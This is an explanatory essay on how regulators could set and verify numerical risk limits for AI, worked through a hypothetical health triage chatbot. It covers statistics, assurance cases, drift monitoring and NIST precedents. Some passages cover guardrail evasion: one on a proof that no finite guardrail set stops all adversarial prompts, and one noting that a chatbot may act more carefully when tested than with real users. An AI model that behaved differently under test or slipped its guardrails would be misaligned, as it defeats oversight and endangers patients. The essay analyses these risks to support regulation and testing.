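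Altman and Brockman went further and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, this puts control ahead of any benefit. But if every attempt to build superintelligence has some chance of ending human control, an absolute rule must either forbid all attempts or set a probability below which the chance no longer counts. A limit could start with things that people can check, such as whether operators can still shut the system down and reverse what it has done, but somebody would still have to accept or reject the remaining risk.

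### A limit for the chatbot

The chatbot's estimated risk of death is 1 in a million per user per year. Among 5 million users, that means 5 deaths a year, and there could be 113. The risk per user depends on who counts as a user. If another 5 million people joined and asked only about sunburn, it would halve to 1 in 2 million, but the number of deaths would stay the same. For a user with an emergency, the estimated risk is 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000.

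A nurse line offers a standard that does not depend on the number of users. Suppose, hypothetically, that its nurses under-triage 3% of emergencies. Suppose also that informed users in a survey would accept a risk of 2 in a million a year. The rules then give these verdicts:

| Rule | If the chatbot causes 5 deaths a year | If it causes 113 |
|---|---|---|
| No riskier than driving, at about 1 in 10,000 a year | Passes | Passes |
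| 1,000 times safer than driving, because patients have no alternative | Fails | Fails |
| No more than the 2 in a million that users say they accept | Passes | Fails |
| Benefits of $100 million exceed the cost of the deaths | Passes | Fails |
| Under-triages no more than the nurses' 3% | Passes, at 2% | Fails, at 4.5% |
| Causes no more deaths than nurses would | Fails | Fails |
| British two-limit scheme | Just reaches the broadly acceptable level | Must add safeguards where practicable |

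At 0.2 deaths a year, the chatbot would pass under every rule. The first two rows both use Starr's approach and differ only in whether using the chatbot is voluntary. Voluntary use could become involuntary if a hospital closed its nurse line to save money.

A chatbot can have a lower under-triage rate than nurses and still be more dangerous. The chatbot misses 2,000 emergencies a year and nurses miss 3,000, but in the earlier hypothetical comparison nurses would cause only 2 deaths. That could happen if nurses mostly missed milder emergencies, or told callers to ring back if they got worse.

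Even so, 3% is a defensible limit. Patients already rely on nurse lines with that error rate, and testers can measure the chatbot's rate before anyone gets hurt, using the same cases and the same definition of an emergency for the chatbot and the nurses. A limit on deaths would be closer to what people care about, but the developer could not show whether the chatbot met it. The regulator should say openly that, on the developer's best estimates, a chatbot exactly at the 3% limit would cause 7.5 deaths a year, and that the uncertainty in the other two links makes anything from 0.6 to 75 possible.

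The regulator could avoid some of the danger from the proxy by also setting limits for each serious condition and for needless referrals. If follow-up of real patients showed that the chatbot's mistakes were deadlier than the nurses', the regulator would have good reason to lower the 3% threshold.

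## Showing that a system stays within the threshold

Suppose the regulator limits the hypothetical health chatbot's under-triage rate to 3%, the same as the nurses' rate. If the chatbot under-triages 20 of 1,000 test emergencies (2.0%), its true rate could still be above 3%.

The regulator can mistakenly pass a chatbot that is over the limit or fail one that is under it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international metrology guide also known as JCGM 106, calls these mistakes false acceptance and false rejection. The probability of a false acceptance is the consumer's risk, because the consumer often suffers the consequences. The probability of a false rejection is the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell a product that was good enough. Patients could suffer from either mistake, since a false rejection of the chatbot might leave them using a search engine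 that gives worse advice.

### Decision rules and guard bands

A decision rule states how a tester should account for measurement uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, a product passes if its measured value is within the limit. If the limit is 3%, a product that measures exactly 3% passes, although there is roughly an even chance that its true value is higher.

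Under guarded acceptance, the measured value must be better than the limit by a margin called a guard band. The default rule in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, uses a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a part that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit.

OIML gives the example of a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. With a small guard band, inspectors pass 83 of the 90 good resistors and one of the 10 bad ones. This reduces the share of bad resistors that customers get from 10% to about 1%, but the factory also rejects seven good ones.

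For the chatbot, the regulator could require the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be no higher than 3%. With 1,000 independent cases, Wilson's formula then allows at most 21 failures, so the guard band runs from 2.1% to 3%. Simple acceptance would allow 30 failures. The two rules give these chances of passing:

| Chatbot's true under-triage rate | Simple acceptance | With the guard band |
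|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 64% |
| 3% | 55% | 5% |
| 3.5% | 22% | Under 1% |

The guard band protects patients from the chatbot in the last row, but it also fails the chatbot in the first row about 36% of the time. Testing more cases can reduce both risks. With 4,000 independent cases and the same rule, a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would fail less than 1% of the time.

The chatbot failed 20 of the 1,000 cases, and the rule allows 21. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.9%, and it would pass. But the developer wrote ten versions of each emergency, so the 1,000 cases provide only about as much information as 270 independent ones. This raises the upper bound to about 4%, and the chatbot fails. To pass, it would have had to fail no more than 12 of the 1,000 cases.

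The confidence level can also change the verdict. The two-sided 95% interval for 1,000 independent cases had an upper limit of 3.1%, because it allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. A regulator using that interval would fail the chatbot even if every case were independent. The regulator should fix the confidence level and the treatment of related cases before the test, because anyone who chose them after seeing the 20 failures could choose the verdict.

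OIML treats choosing the acceptance limits, and therefore how much consumer's risk to allow, as a business or policy decision. A guard band does not correct a biased test, such as one where the chatbot behaves more carefully than it does with real users.

### How much testing a low limit requires

A system that never fails a test might still fail later. Suppose it has a probability p of failing on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that it would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were p:

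(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Testing without a failure | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of emergencies | 100 emergencies | One doctor could grade them in a few hours |
| 1 in a million conversations | 3 million conversations | One doctor reading one a minute would need about 25 working years |
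| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 1,000 copies of the system would have to run for about 340 years |

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, calculated the figure of 275 million miles from the death rate on American roads. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far without a driver, but the figure applies only if nobody dies in those miles. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

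NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot show the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Ordinary testing would take far too long to confirm such rates. Engineers also use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these models still require too much testing.

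Another way to make a system more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can take over if another fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers on different teams can make the same mistake or misunderstand the same instruction. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. To find out whether two versions fail together once in 10 billion hours, testers would again need to run them for billions of hours.

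This argument does not apply to the 3% limit, which the developer can check with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but it would apply to a limit on rare disasters. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

### What to add to testing

Regulators certify aircraft to a standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that regulators can do this because they don't rely on testing alone. Without other information, a billion hours of testing without a failure gives only about even odds of another billion hours without one. Those tests would take one copy of the system about 115,000 years.

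Engineers can get other information by examining how a system works and how people built it. If this makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They also do not need to show in advance that a fleet will be safe for its whole life. Suppose the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year. Engineers then need about 10,000 hours of testing before that year, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks. The first year's flights provide evidence for the second, and so on.

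The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that this method, called bootstrapping, exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that experience then lowers the estimate of it. They also require the earlier confidence in the design, because without it the first year's passengers would be taking part in the test.

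That confidence is mostly missing for AI, because engineers cannot examine a trained model as they would an autopilot. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its mistakes. For example, an ordinary program, every line of which an engineer can read, could display the emergency number whenever somebody types "chest pain", whatever the chatbot says.

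Such a program would miss a man who writes that his arm feels heavy and he can't stop sweating. Catching him requires a system that understands language, probably another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty with driverless cars, where a guard may need AI to recognise other vehicles. They suggest several layers of different guards. Two guards that each missed 10% of the chatbot's mistakes would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. But unusual wording could confuse both, so the developer should test them together.

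They would set out all this evidence in an assurance case. Its top claim would be that the chatbot under-triages no more than 3% of emergencies. Below that, they would list the claims it depends on, for instance that the test cases resemble real emergencies, that the doctors graded them correctly, and that the chatbot on sale is the version that was tested. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer who finds that the developer changed the model after the test can then see why the 2.0% no longer supports the top claim.

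### A certificate for a system nobody can inspect

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify AI systems without access to their internal workings. A public authority first chooses an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer tests the system only after δ and ε are set, and the system gets a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

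This keeps Lowrance's two questions separate. It also lets any outsider with access to the system check the answer to the second question by repeating the test with the same δ and ε, which can confirm or overturn the certificate.

The statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, were originally designed to measure how easily small changes to an input make a neural network give a wrong answer. For a car's automatic brakes, the test would work like this:

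1. Choose random images of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many small random changes to each image, simulating effects such as glare or a scratched lens.
3. For each altered image, record the system's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, mathematically transforming them if necessary, and use the distribution to estimate how often the wrong answer would win.
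5. Average the estimates for all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step can estimate the probability of failures that never occurred during the test. This saves a lot of testing, but for very rare failures it relies on the far end of the curve, where the testers have little or no data. The scores also do not always follow a normal distribution, and with language models, random typing errors often produced scores that failed the check for one. In one comparison the method still estimated robustness at 94.44%, close to the true 94.61%, but Levy and Perl would not issue a formal certificate unless the scores were normally distributed.

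An error of 0.17 percentage points would matter little for a limit of 3%, but it would be 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl use in their braking example. That example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real car.

The margin in the fifth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1:

margin = √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

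Here n is the number of independent samples and α is the accepted chance that the true average is above the bound. For the chatbot's 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Adding this to the measured 2.0% gives an upper bound of 5.9%, so the chatbot fails. The developer would need about 15,000 independent cases with the same failure rate to bring the bound down to 3%. Wilson's formula gives a much tighter bound because it uses the fact that failures are rare.

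To show with 99% confidence that a system's risk of failure is no more than one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if none of them reveals any risk. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, which is useful, but here the required sample is too large to test.

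The method also starts with inputs that the system gets right. If the chatbot missed every description of a stroke, the developer would have none to alter and would learn nothing about strokes from the test. The developer would have to measure ordinary mistakes separately and add them to the total.

Even a valid certificate depends on conditions that may not hold in use:

- **Adversaries.** RoMA treats failures as random accidents and excludes deliberate attacks. A random change might find a weakness once in a billion tries, but an attacker searches for it and can share it with thousands of other people.
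- **Changing use.** The certificate covers only the conditions in ε. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects when a system has left them and switches to a safe fallback. The chatbot could transfer somebody to a nurse if he wrote in a language that the developer had not tested.
- **Updates.** A developer must test the system again after a material change. Repeated tests create their own problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 updates, each with a true rate of exactly 3%, and each has a 5% chance of passing. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰).

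The last problem is easy to overlook because each test looks sound by itself. A regulator could require the developer to report every failed attempt, use fresh cases each time and meet a stricter limit after a failure.

### How a verdict goes out of date

The chatbot can exceed its limit without any update if its users change, because the earlier test measured its error rate on a different mix of emergencies. Suppose it misses 6% of strokes and heart attacks and 1% of other emergencies. If strokes and heart attacks make up 20% of emergencies, its overall under-triage rate is 2.0%. If older people start using it and that share rises to 50%, the rate becomes 3.5%.

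Engineers call such changes drift. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), drew on three workshops and 87 papers to find out why it is hard to monitor AI after release. They divide the work into six categories, which for the chatbot could mean:

| Category | What the developer would check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether it still recognises emergencies |
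| Operations | Whether it answers promptly when many people use it at once |
| Human factors | Whether users understand the advice and trust it too much |
| Security | Whether attackers can make it give dangerous advice |
| Compliance | Whether it still follows medical and privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it makes people healthier overall |

To measure the under-triage rate after release, the developer has to know which conversations described emergencies. Doctors wrote the answers for the test cases, but real users' messages come without a diagnosis. A man who describes indigestion may have a heart attack the next day, and the developer may never hear about it. Rao and colleagues found that the correct answers needed to check a system in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Following up with patients would help, but it would require access to their medical records,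 which raises privacy problems.

A developer can detect some drift without diagnoses. If the share of messages about strokes doubles, the developer has reason to run a new test before anybody knows whether the chatbot is missing more strokes. But the workshop participants had no agreed baselines and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Without such a threshold, a developer can see the chatbot getting worse and keep postponing action.

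Finding a problem also does not reveal its cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports, found that the two most frequently reported challenges were isolating the root cause and gaps in skills and organisation. A rise in missed emergencies could come from a model update, a fault in another part of the product or a change in users. Ziosi and colleagues point out that data on where and how people use models often come from voluntary reports and surveys, so the company that built the underlying model may know even less about the cause.

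Attackers can also make a verdict out of date. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and said it showed that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Vassilev's paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

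In Vassilev's proof, a checker is a program that tries to verify statements about forbidden prompts. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of those prompts.
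3. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found the verified one, and output that prompt.
4. If n is large enough, this search program is shorter than n. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

The theorem therefore shows that for any checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because the statement in the proof is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocked every message would let no harmful prompt through, although it would make the chatbot useless. Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length but still allow far more prompts than anyone could test.

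Even on Vassilev's reading, the result does not show what share of harmful prompts get through, how long an attacker would need to find one that does, or whether a particular system is above or below a limit. The theorem could hold for both a chatbot that anyone can trick in a minute and one that would take a government's resources to trick. It also has no bearing on how often the chatbot fails to recognize that an ordinary user is having a heart attack.

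There is reason to be suspicious of a promise that nobody will ever get past a chatbot's guardrails. A regulator could instead limit how often a skilled team succeeds in a fixed number of attempts, or require that an attack cost more than a given amount. The tests would need to be repeated regularly, because attackers keep learning. To make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails frequently, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

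### Who has to prove what

Suppose doctors grade how the chatbot handled 1,000 independent emergencies from real use. If they find 21 failures or fewer, Wilson's formula shows with 95% confidence that the under-triage rate is below 3%. If they find 39 or more, it shows with the same confidence that the rate is above 3%. Anything from 22 to 38 failures is inconclusive. If the cases are instead correlated and provide only as much information as 270 independent ones, the inconclusive range widens to 13 to 47 failures.

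A chatbot with 30 failures therefore stays on sale if the regulator has to prove that it is over the limit, and comes off sale if the developer has to prove that it is under. Traffic police have to prove that a driver was over the limit. In an example from OIML, the police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. Where the speed limit is 100 km/h, they issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Aviation and nuclear regulators generally require the company to prove that its system is within the limit.

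There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the chatbot's developer before release. The developer controls the product, has the best access to data and earns money from sales. Who bears the burden also affects how much the developer will test. If the regulator had to prove that the chatbot was dangerous, the developer could benefit from testing very little, because a small sample rarely proves anything. A developer that has to prove its chatbot is safe enough has a reason to test more, since a larger sample helps it pass if the chatbot is under the limit.

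The burden of proof matters most for very low limits. Testing alone can't show that an AI system has less than a one in a billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, and nobody can show that the chance is higher until something goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might need a limit as low as one in a trillion. Choosing who bears the burden is then a decision about how much risk to accept, because such a limit is close to a ban if the developer has to prove that it meets the limit, and close to permission if the regulator has to prove that it doesn't.

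Withdrawing a product after release can also cause harm. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, 8 users a year would die with a search engine and 5 with the chatbot, so withdrawing the chatbot because of an inconclusive test could lead to more deaths. The regulator could instead order withdrawal at 39 or more failures and, from 22 to 38, give the developer a deadline to add safeguards and test more cases. The developer should still have to renew its evidence regularly and after each material update. Otherwise it could keep selling the chatbot for years based on a test of an older model with different users.

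## How NIST and other agencies could set a threshold

NIST has no general power to regulate, but some of the numerical limits it publishes are already binding. Many American states require fuel pumps to meet one, and federal agencies have to meet another when they use face or fingerprint recognition to check who is logging in.

### Fuel pumps and shop scales

A driver cannot tell whether a fuel pump has delivered the amount it shows, but an inspector can check by pumping fuel into a container of known volume. NIST's *Liquid-Measuring Devices* (2025) sets a tolerance of 6 cubic inches, or about 0.5%, for an ordinary pump in a 5-gallon test. The tolerance for a new pump is half as large, which leaves room for wear. The limits apply to delivering too much fuel as well as too little, since a pump that gives away fuel harms the station's owner. If an inspector repeats the test, the results may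 differ from one another by no more than 40% of the tolerance.

The figures come from Handbook 44, a NIST publication that also covers shop scales, taximeters and many other commercial devices. NIST's *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* (2025) says that tolerances in general should be small enough to prevent serious injury to the buyer or seller, but not so small that equipment becomes disproportionately expensive. An error of 0.5% on a $50 purchase is worth 25 cents, and somebody had to judge that drivers could tolerate an error of that size.

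The National Council on Weights and Measures, rather than NIST, makes that judgement. *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Chavez Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025), the handbook's 2026 edition, describes the process. Anyone who wants to change a tolerance fills in a form, giving the arguments that opponents might make. Regional associations of weights and measures officials discuss the proposal in the autumn, a national committee considers it in January, and the Council can vote on it in July. NIST staff give technical advice and publish the result.

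The states then give the numbers legal force. Some states' laws automatically adopt each year's changes to the handbook, while others let a state official modify or reject them. An inspector can reject a pump that fails, and its owner has to get it repaired before using it again. The 2026 edition lists changes to the rules for scales but none to those for fuel pumps, so the 2025 figures still apply.

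Several of the handbook's practices would suit AI. When inspectors use a measuring container without correcting its readings, its error and uncertainty together must be less than one-third of the tolerance, so that an accurate pump does not fail because of the container's error. A similar rule for the hypothetical health chatbot, with its limit of 3%, would require a test accurate to within 1 percentage point, which would take about 1,100 independent emergencies.

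NIST also tells owners to adjust their equipment as close to zero error as practicable, and not to take advantage of the tolerance by setting equipment near its limit. A chatbot's developer could similarly be required to keep reducing missed emergencies after meeting the limit, as a British nuclear operator has to keep reducing risk.

New requirements can apply at first to new equipment only. Officials are supposed to allow a transition long enough to avoid undue hardship, which in some cases is roughly the useful life of the device. A fuel pump may last many years, but a developer may replace an AI model within a year, so the transition for AI could be much shorter.

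### Face and fingerprint recognition

NIST's other binding number limits errors in systems such as face recognition, which often rely on machine learning. These systems can make a false match, accepting an impostor, or a false non-match, rejecting the right person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false-match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone if these affect performance. NIST recommends, but does not require, a false non-match rate below 5%.

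The rate of wrongful rejections can be 500 times higher than the rate of wrongful acceptances because the errors have different consequences. A user who is wrongly rejected can try again or log in another way, while an impostor who is wrongly accepted may get into somebody else's account. The health chatbot's regulator would similarly have to weigh missed emergencies against needless hospital visits.

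The previous edition, from 2017, allowed a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST made the limit ten times stricter because the technology had improved and because it wanted the limit to be closer to other standards, such as the certification programme of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. Like the first figure in the Concorde calculation, the new limit started from existing performance rather than from an estimate of how many break-ins the public would accept.

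The number also depends on several other rules. An impostor who made 50 independent attempts against a system exactly at the limit would have about a 0.5% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). NIST therefore limits failed attempts to 50 in a row, or 100 if the system can detect fakes such as photographs. It also requires a physical device, such as a phone or security key, in addition to the face or fingerprint, and requires agencies to offer an alternative without biometrics.

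The limit of 1 in 10,000 covers only impostors who don't try to look like someone else. NIST recommends a separate limit for deliberate attacks with fakes, which should succeed no more than 7% of the time. It also names an international standard for measuring the false-match rate, so two laboratories should not get different results just because they defined a match differently.

Federal policy requires agencies to follow the guidelines, so the figure is binding on them. Other organisations can choose to use the guidelines. Agencies and companies can get help with checking, because the Kantara Initiative, a private body, certifies services against the guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

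In both cases, somebody other than NIST makes the number binding. But NIST chose the false-match rate itself, while a council votes on the tolerance for fuel pumps. Both numbers also apply to narrow tasks where the right answer is known, such as whose finger is on a scanner. Doctors, by contrast, can disagree about whether a patient's chest pain is an emergency.

### Routes to a binding limit for AI

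Voluntary guidance would be the quickest route. NIST could recommend a 3% limit on under-triage without any new law, and a hospital could use it when choosing a chatbot, though a developer could ignore it. A legislature, regulator or customer can later require compliance with the guidance, as states do with Handbook 44. NIST would therefore need to write the recommendation precisely enough for others to check compliance, which they could not do with "keep missed emergencies low."

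A slower route is through the private organisations that write technical standards. In March 2025, NIST announced a project to write "zero drafts", early drafts of standards that it gives to those organisations. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines one of them. NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. That committee could then propose it to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor.

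An international standard would let a developer use the same test in many countries, and regulators could cite it. But NIST thinks AI testing is changing too fast for a specific technical standard, so this draft would define terms and help organisations choose their own methods, without setting a test or a threshold for the chatbot.

It is also unclear how much such standards achieve. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, says there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards increases innovation and trust. Lane suggests comparing organisations affected by a standard with similar unaffected ones. This would be worth doing for a threshold too, because missed emergencies might fall even without the limit as models improve. Lane also cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects concerned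 measurement, and that none addressed how to measure the effects of deployed AI on society.

Agencies that regulate particular uses of AI have more power than NIST. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles. These agencies know their fields, collect reports of injuries and can act against dangerous products. The FDA could use a NIST test of under-triage, which is rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, and set its own limit on how often it may occur.

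The weakness is that some products do not clearly belong to any one regulator. The chatbot's developer might argue that it is a source of general information, not a medical device. No single regulator covers everything the model behind it can do. Courts can also strike down a limit, as they did with OSHA's first attempt to lower the benzene limit.

Agencies could set a threshold through federal purchasing rules without a new regulator or a new standard. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI when agencies are buying it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, could refuse to buy any triage chatbot that has not met the 3% limit. If the developer sold the same product to everyone, other patients would benefit too.

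But purchasing rules protect only the users of products the government buys, unless the developer sells the same version elsewhere. A developer with enough other customers can also give up the contract. An administration that wanted cheaper or faster purchases could drop the limit without asking Congress.

### State laws and federal control over releases

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes New York's and California's laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

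| State | In force from | Some of the main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine may matter less than the bad publicity.

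Illinois was the first state to require such audits. An auditor can make it harder for a developer to ignore its own safety framework. But if the framework promises only to keep risk at "an acceptable level", the auditor can check whether the developer followed its procedures, but has no number to compare with the developer's risk estimate. A state could fix this by requiring every framework to state an accepted probability for each severe harm, even if developers could choose the figure at first. The public could then compare developers, and the state would have some evidence for choosing a common limit later.

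State laws can also conflict. NIST urges states to adopt Handbook 44 even if they disagree with some details, because manufacturers pass on the cost of building different equipment for different states. The same argument favours a common test for AI. It is a weaker argument for a common limit, since a developer that meets the strictest state's limit can sell the same product everywhere. These state laws cover only large developers of frontier models, so a small company that built a health chatbot on somebody else's model might not have to do anything.

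The federal government has taken a more forceful and less public approach. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

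These events show that the government can stop a release within days, which the other routes could not do. That speed would be valuable if a model were about to cause a catastrophe. But as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, developers don't know what limit to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Export controls are also poorly suited to deciding whether Americans should use a product, because they exist to control what leaves the country.

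The government could keep the emergency power and still publish the rule for using it. It might have to keep some test questions secret, such as those about biological weapons, but it could publish the harm it wants to prevent, the probability of that harm it will accept, and the standard of proof.

### A procedure in seven steps

A regulator could set a limit for the health chatbot much as the NRC set its safety goals, with a public consultation and a trial period, but with the measurement work done first:

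1. **Choose one use.** The regulator covers only chatbots that advise the public on whether to seek urgent care. It leaves out drug doses and therapy, which need other tests.
2. **Publish the measurand and the test method.** NIST, working with doctors, defines an emergency, an under-triage and an acceptable sample of cases. It also fixes the decision rule. The actual test cases stay secret.
3. **Report current performance.** Independent laboratories test the chatbots already on sale, and nurse lines, on the same cases. Without these results, nobody would know whether a limit of 3% would ban every product or none.
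4. **Consult on several candidate limits, with their consequences.** People comment on a choice between stated outcomes instead of a single figure that the regulator already prefers.
5. **Let an accountable body decide.** The regulator, or the legislature, chooses a limit and explains in writing why it rejected the others.
6. **Run a trial period.** For perhaps a year, developers have to report their results but can stay on the market if they miss the limit, unless the danger is obvious. The regulator follows up patients to find out whether a lower under-triage rate really means fewer deaths.
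7. **Set a date for revision.** The regulator reviews the limit after, say, two years. The old limit stays in force until a new one replaces it, so a company cannot escape it by delaying the review.

For the fourth step, the regulator could publish a table like this one. It uses the developer's hypothetical estimates, and the decision rule is the one-sided 95% bound from Wilson's formula.

| Limit on under-triage | Deaths a year at the limit | Range, given the uncertainty in the other links | Failures allowed in 1,000 independent cases |
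|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.2–25 | 4 |
| 2% | 5 | 0.4–50 | 12 |
| 3% | 7.5 | 0.6–75 | 21 |
| 4% | 10 | 0.8–100 | 29 |

A chatbot that failed 20 of the 1,000 cases would meet the 3% and 4% limits but not the other two. Anyone who wanted a 2% limit would therefore have to argue for taking it off the market, at least until its developer improved it or produced stronger evidence.

The table should also show the drawbacks of a stricter threshold. Suppose a developer could get from 3% to 1% only by making the chatbot more cautious, which would send an extra 1% of people without an emergency to urgent care. That would cause 99,000 needless referrals a year and prevent about five deaths on the best estimates, or nearly 20,000 referrals for each death prevented. A patients' group might think this worthwhile. An overcrowded hospital might reply that the extra visitors would delay care for other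 people, some of whom would die.

Large organisations have an advantage in consultations like this. Earlier drafts of the digital identity guidelines received 4,000 comments from 140 organisations, an average of about 29 each, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full digital identity guidelines update since 2017*. Few patients have the time or expertise to write that many comments on a technical document. The regulator could pay a randomly chosen group of patients to spend a few days with the evidence, and publish the patients' preferred limit beside the companies'.

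The NRC took about five years, which would be far too slow for AI, but a regulator that has chosen a limit on missed emergencies does not have to choose again whenever a developer releases a model. It may have to update the test more often than the limit, as people use chatbots in new ways. A harder test would make the limit stricter in practice even if the number stayed at 3%, just as a more sensitive laboratory test made the FDA's ban on drug residues stricter. The regulator could measure how much harder the test had become by testing nurses again on the new cases.

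When revising the limit, the regulator should also consider what chatbots can now achieve. If most got below 1%, a limit of 3% would protect patients from only the worst products, and the regulator could tighten it, as NIST tightened the false-match rate.

The procedure would be much harder to use for the risk that a general-purpose model helps someone cause an epidemic. The second step would have no accepted quantity to measure, and the third could produce little evidence. A regulator could still consult on how much risk was acceptable. In the meantime, it would have to enforce something testable, such as a limit on successful attacks against the model's safeguards, and say openly how weakly that limit was linked to the risk.

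### Whether NIST should choose the number

In the fifth step, the regulator, not NIST, chooses the limit. There is a reasonable case for letting NIST choose instead. Its staff would understand the test better than most legislators and would know if a proposed limit was too low for anyone to check. NIST makes no AI products and has no past approvals to defend, as a regulator might. It also has experience, having chosen the false-match rate that federal agencies use.

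But NIST's expertise is in measurement. Using the developer's estimates, its scientists can calculate that moving from 3% to 2% would prevent about 2.5 deaths a year. They have no special knowledge of whether preventing those deaths is worth the additional needless referrals, and voters cannot remove them if they choose badly. The false-match rate is less troubling because the people it affects always have another way to log in, whereas a patient whose heart attack the chatbot misses may die before anyone else catches it.

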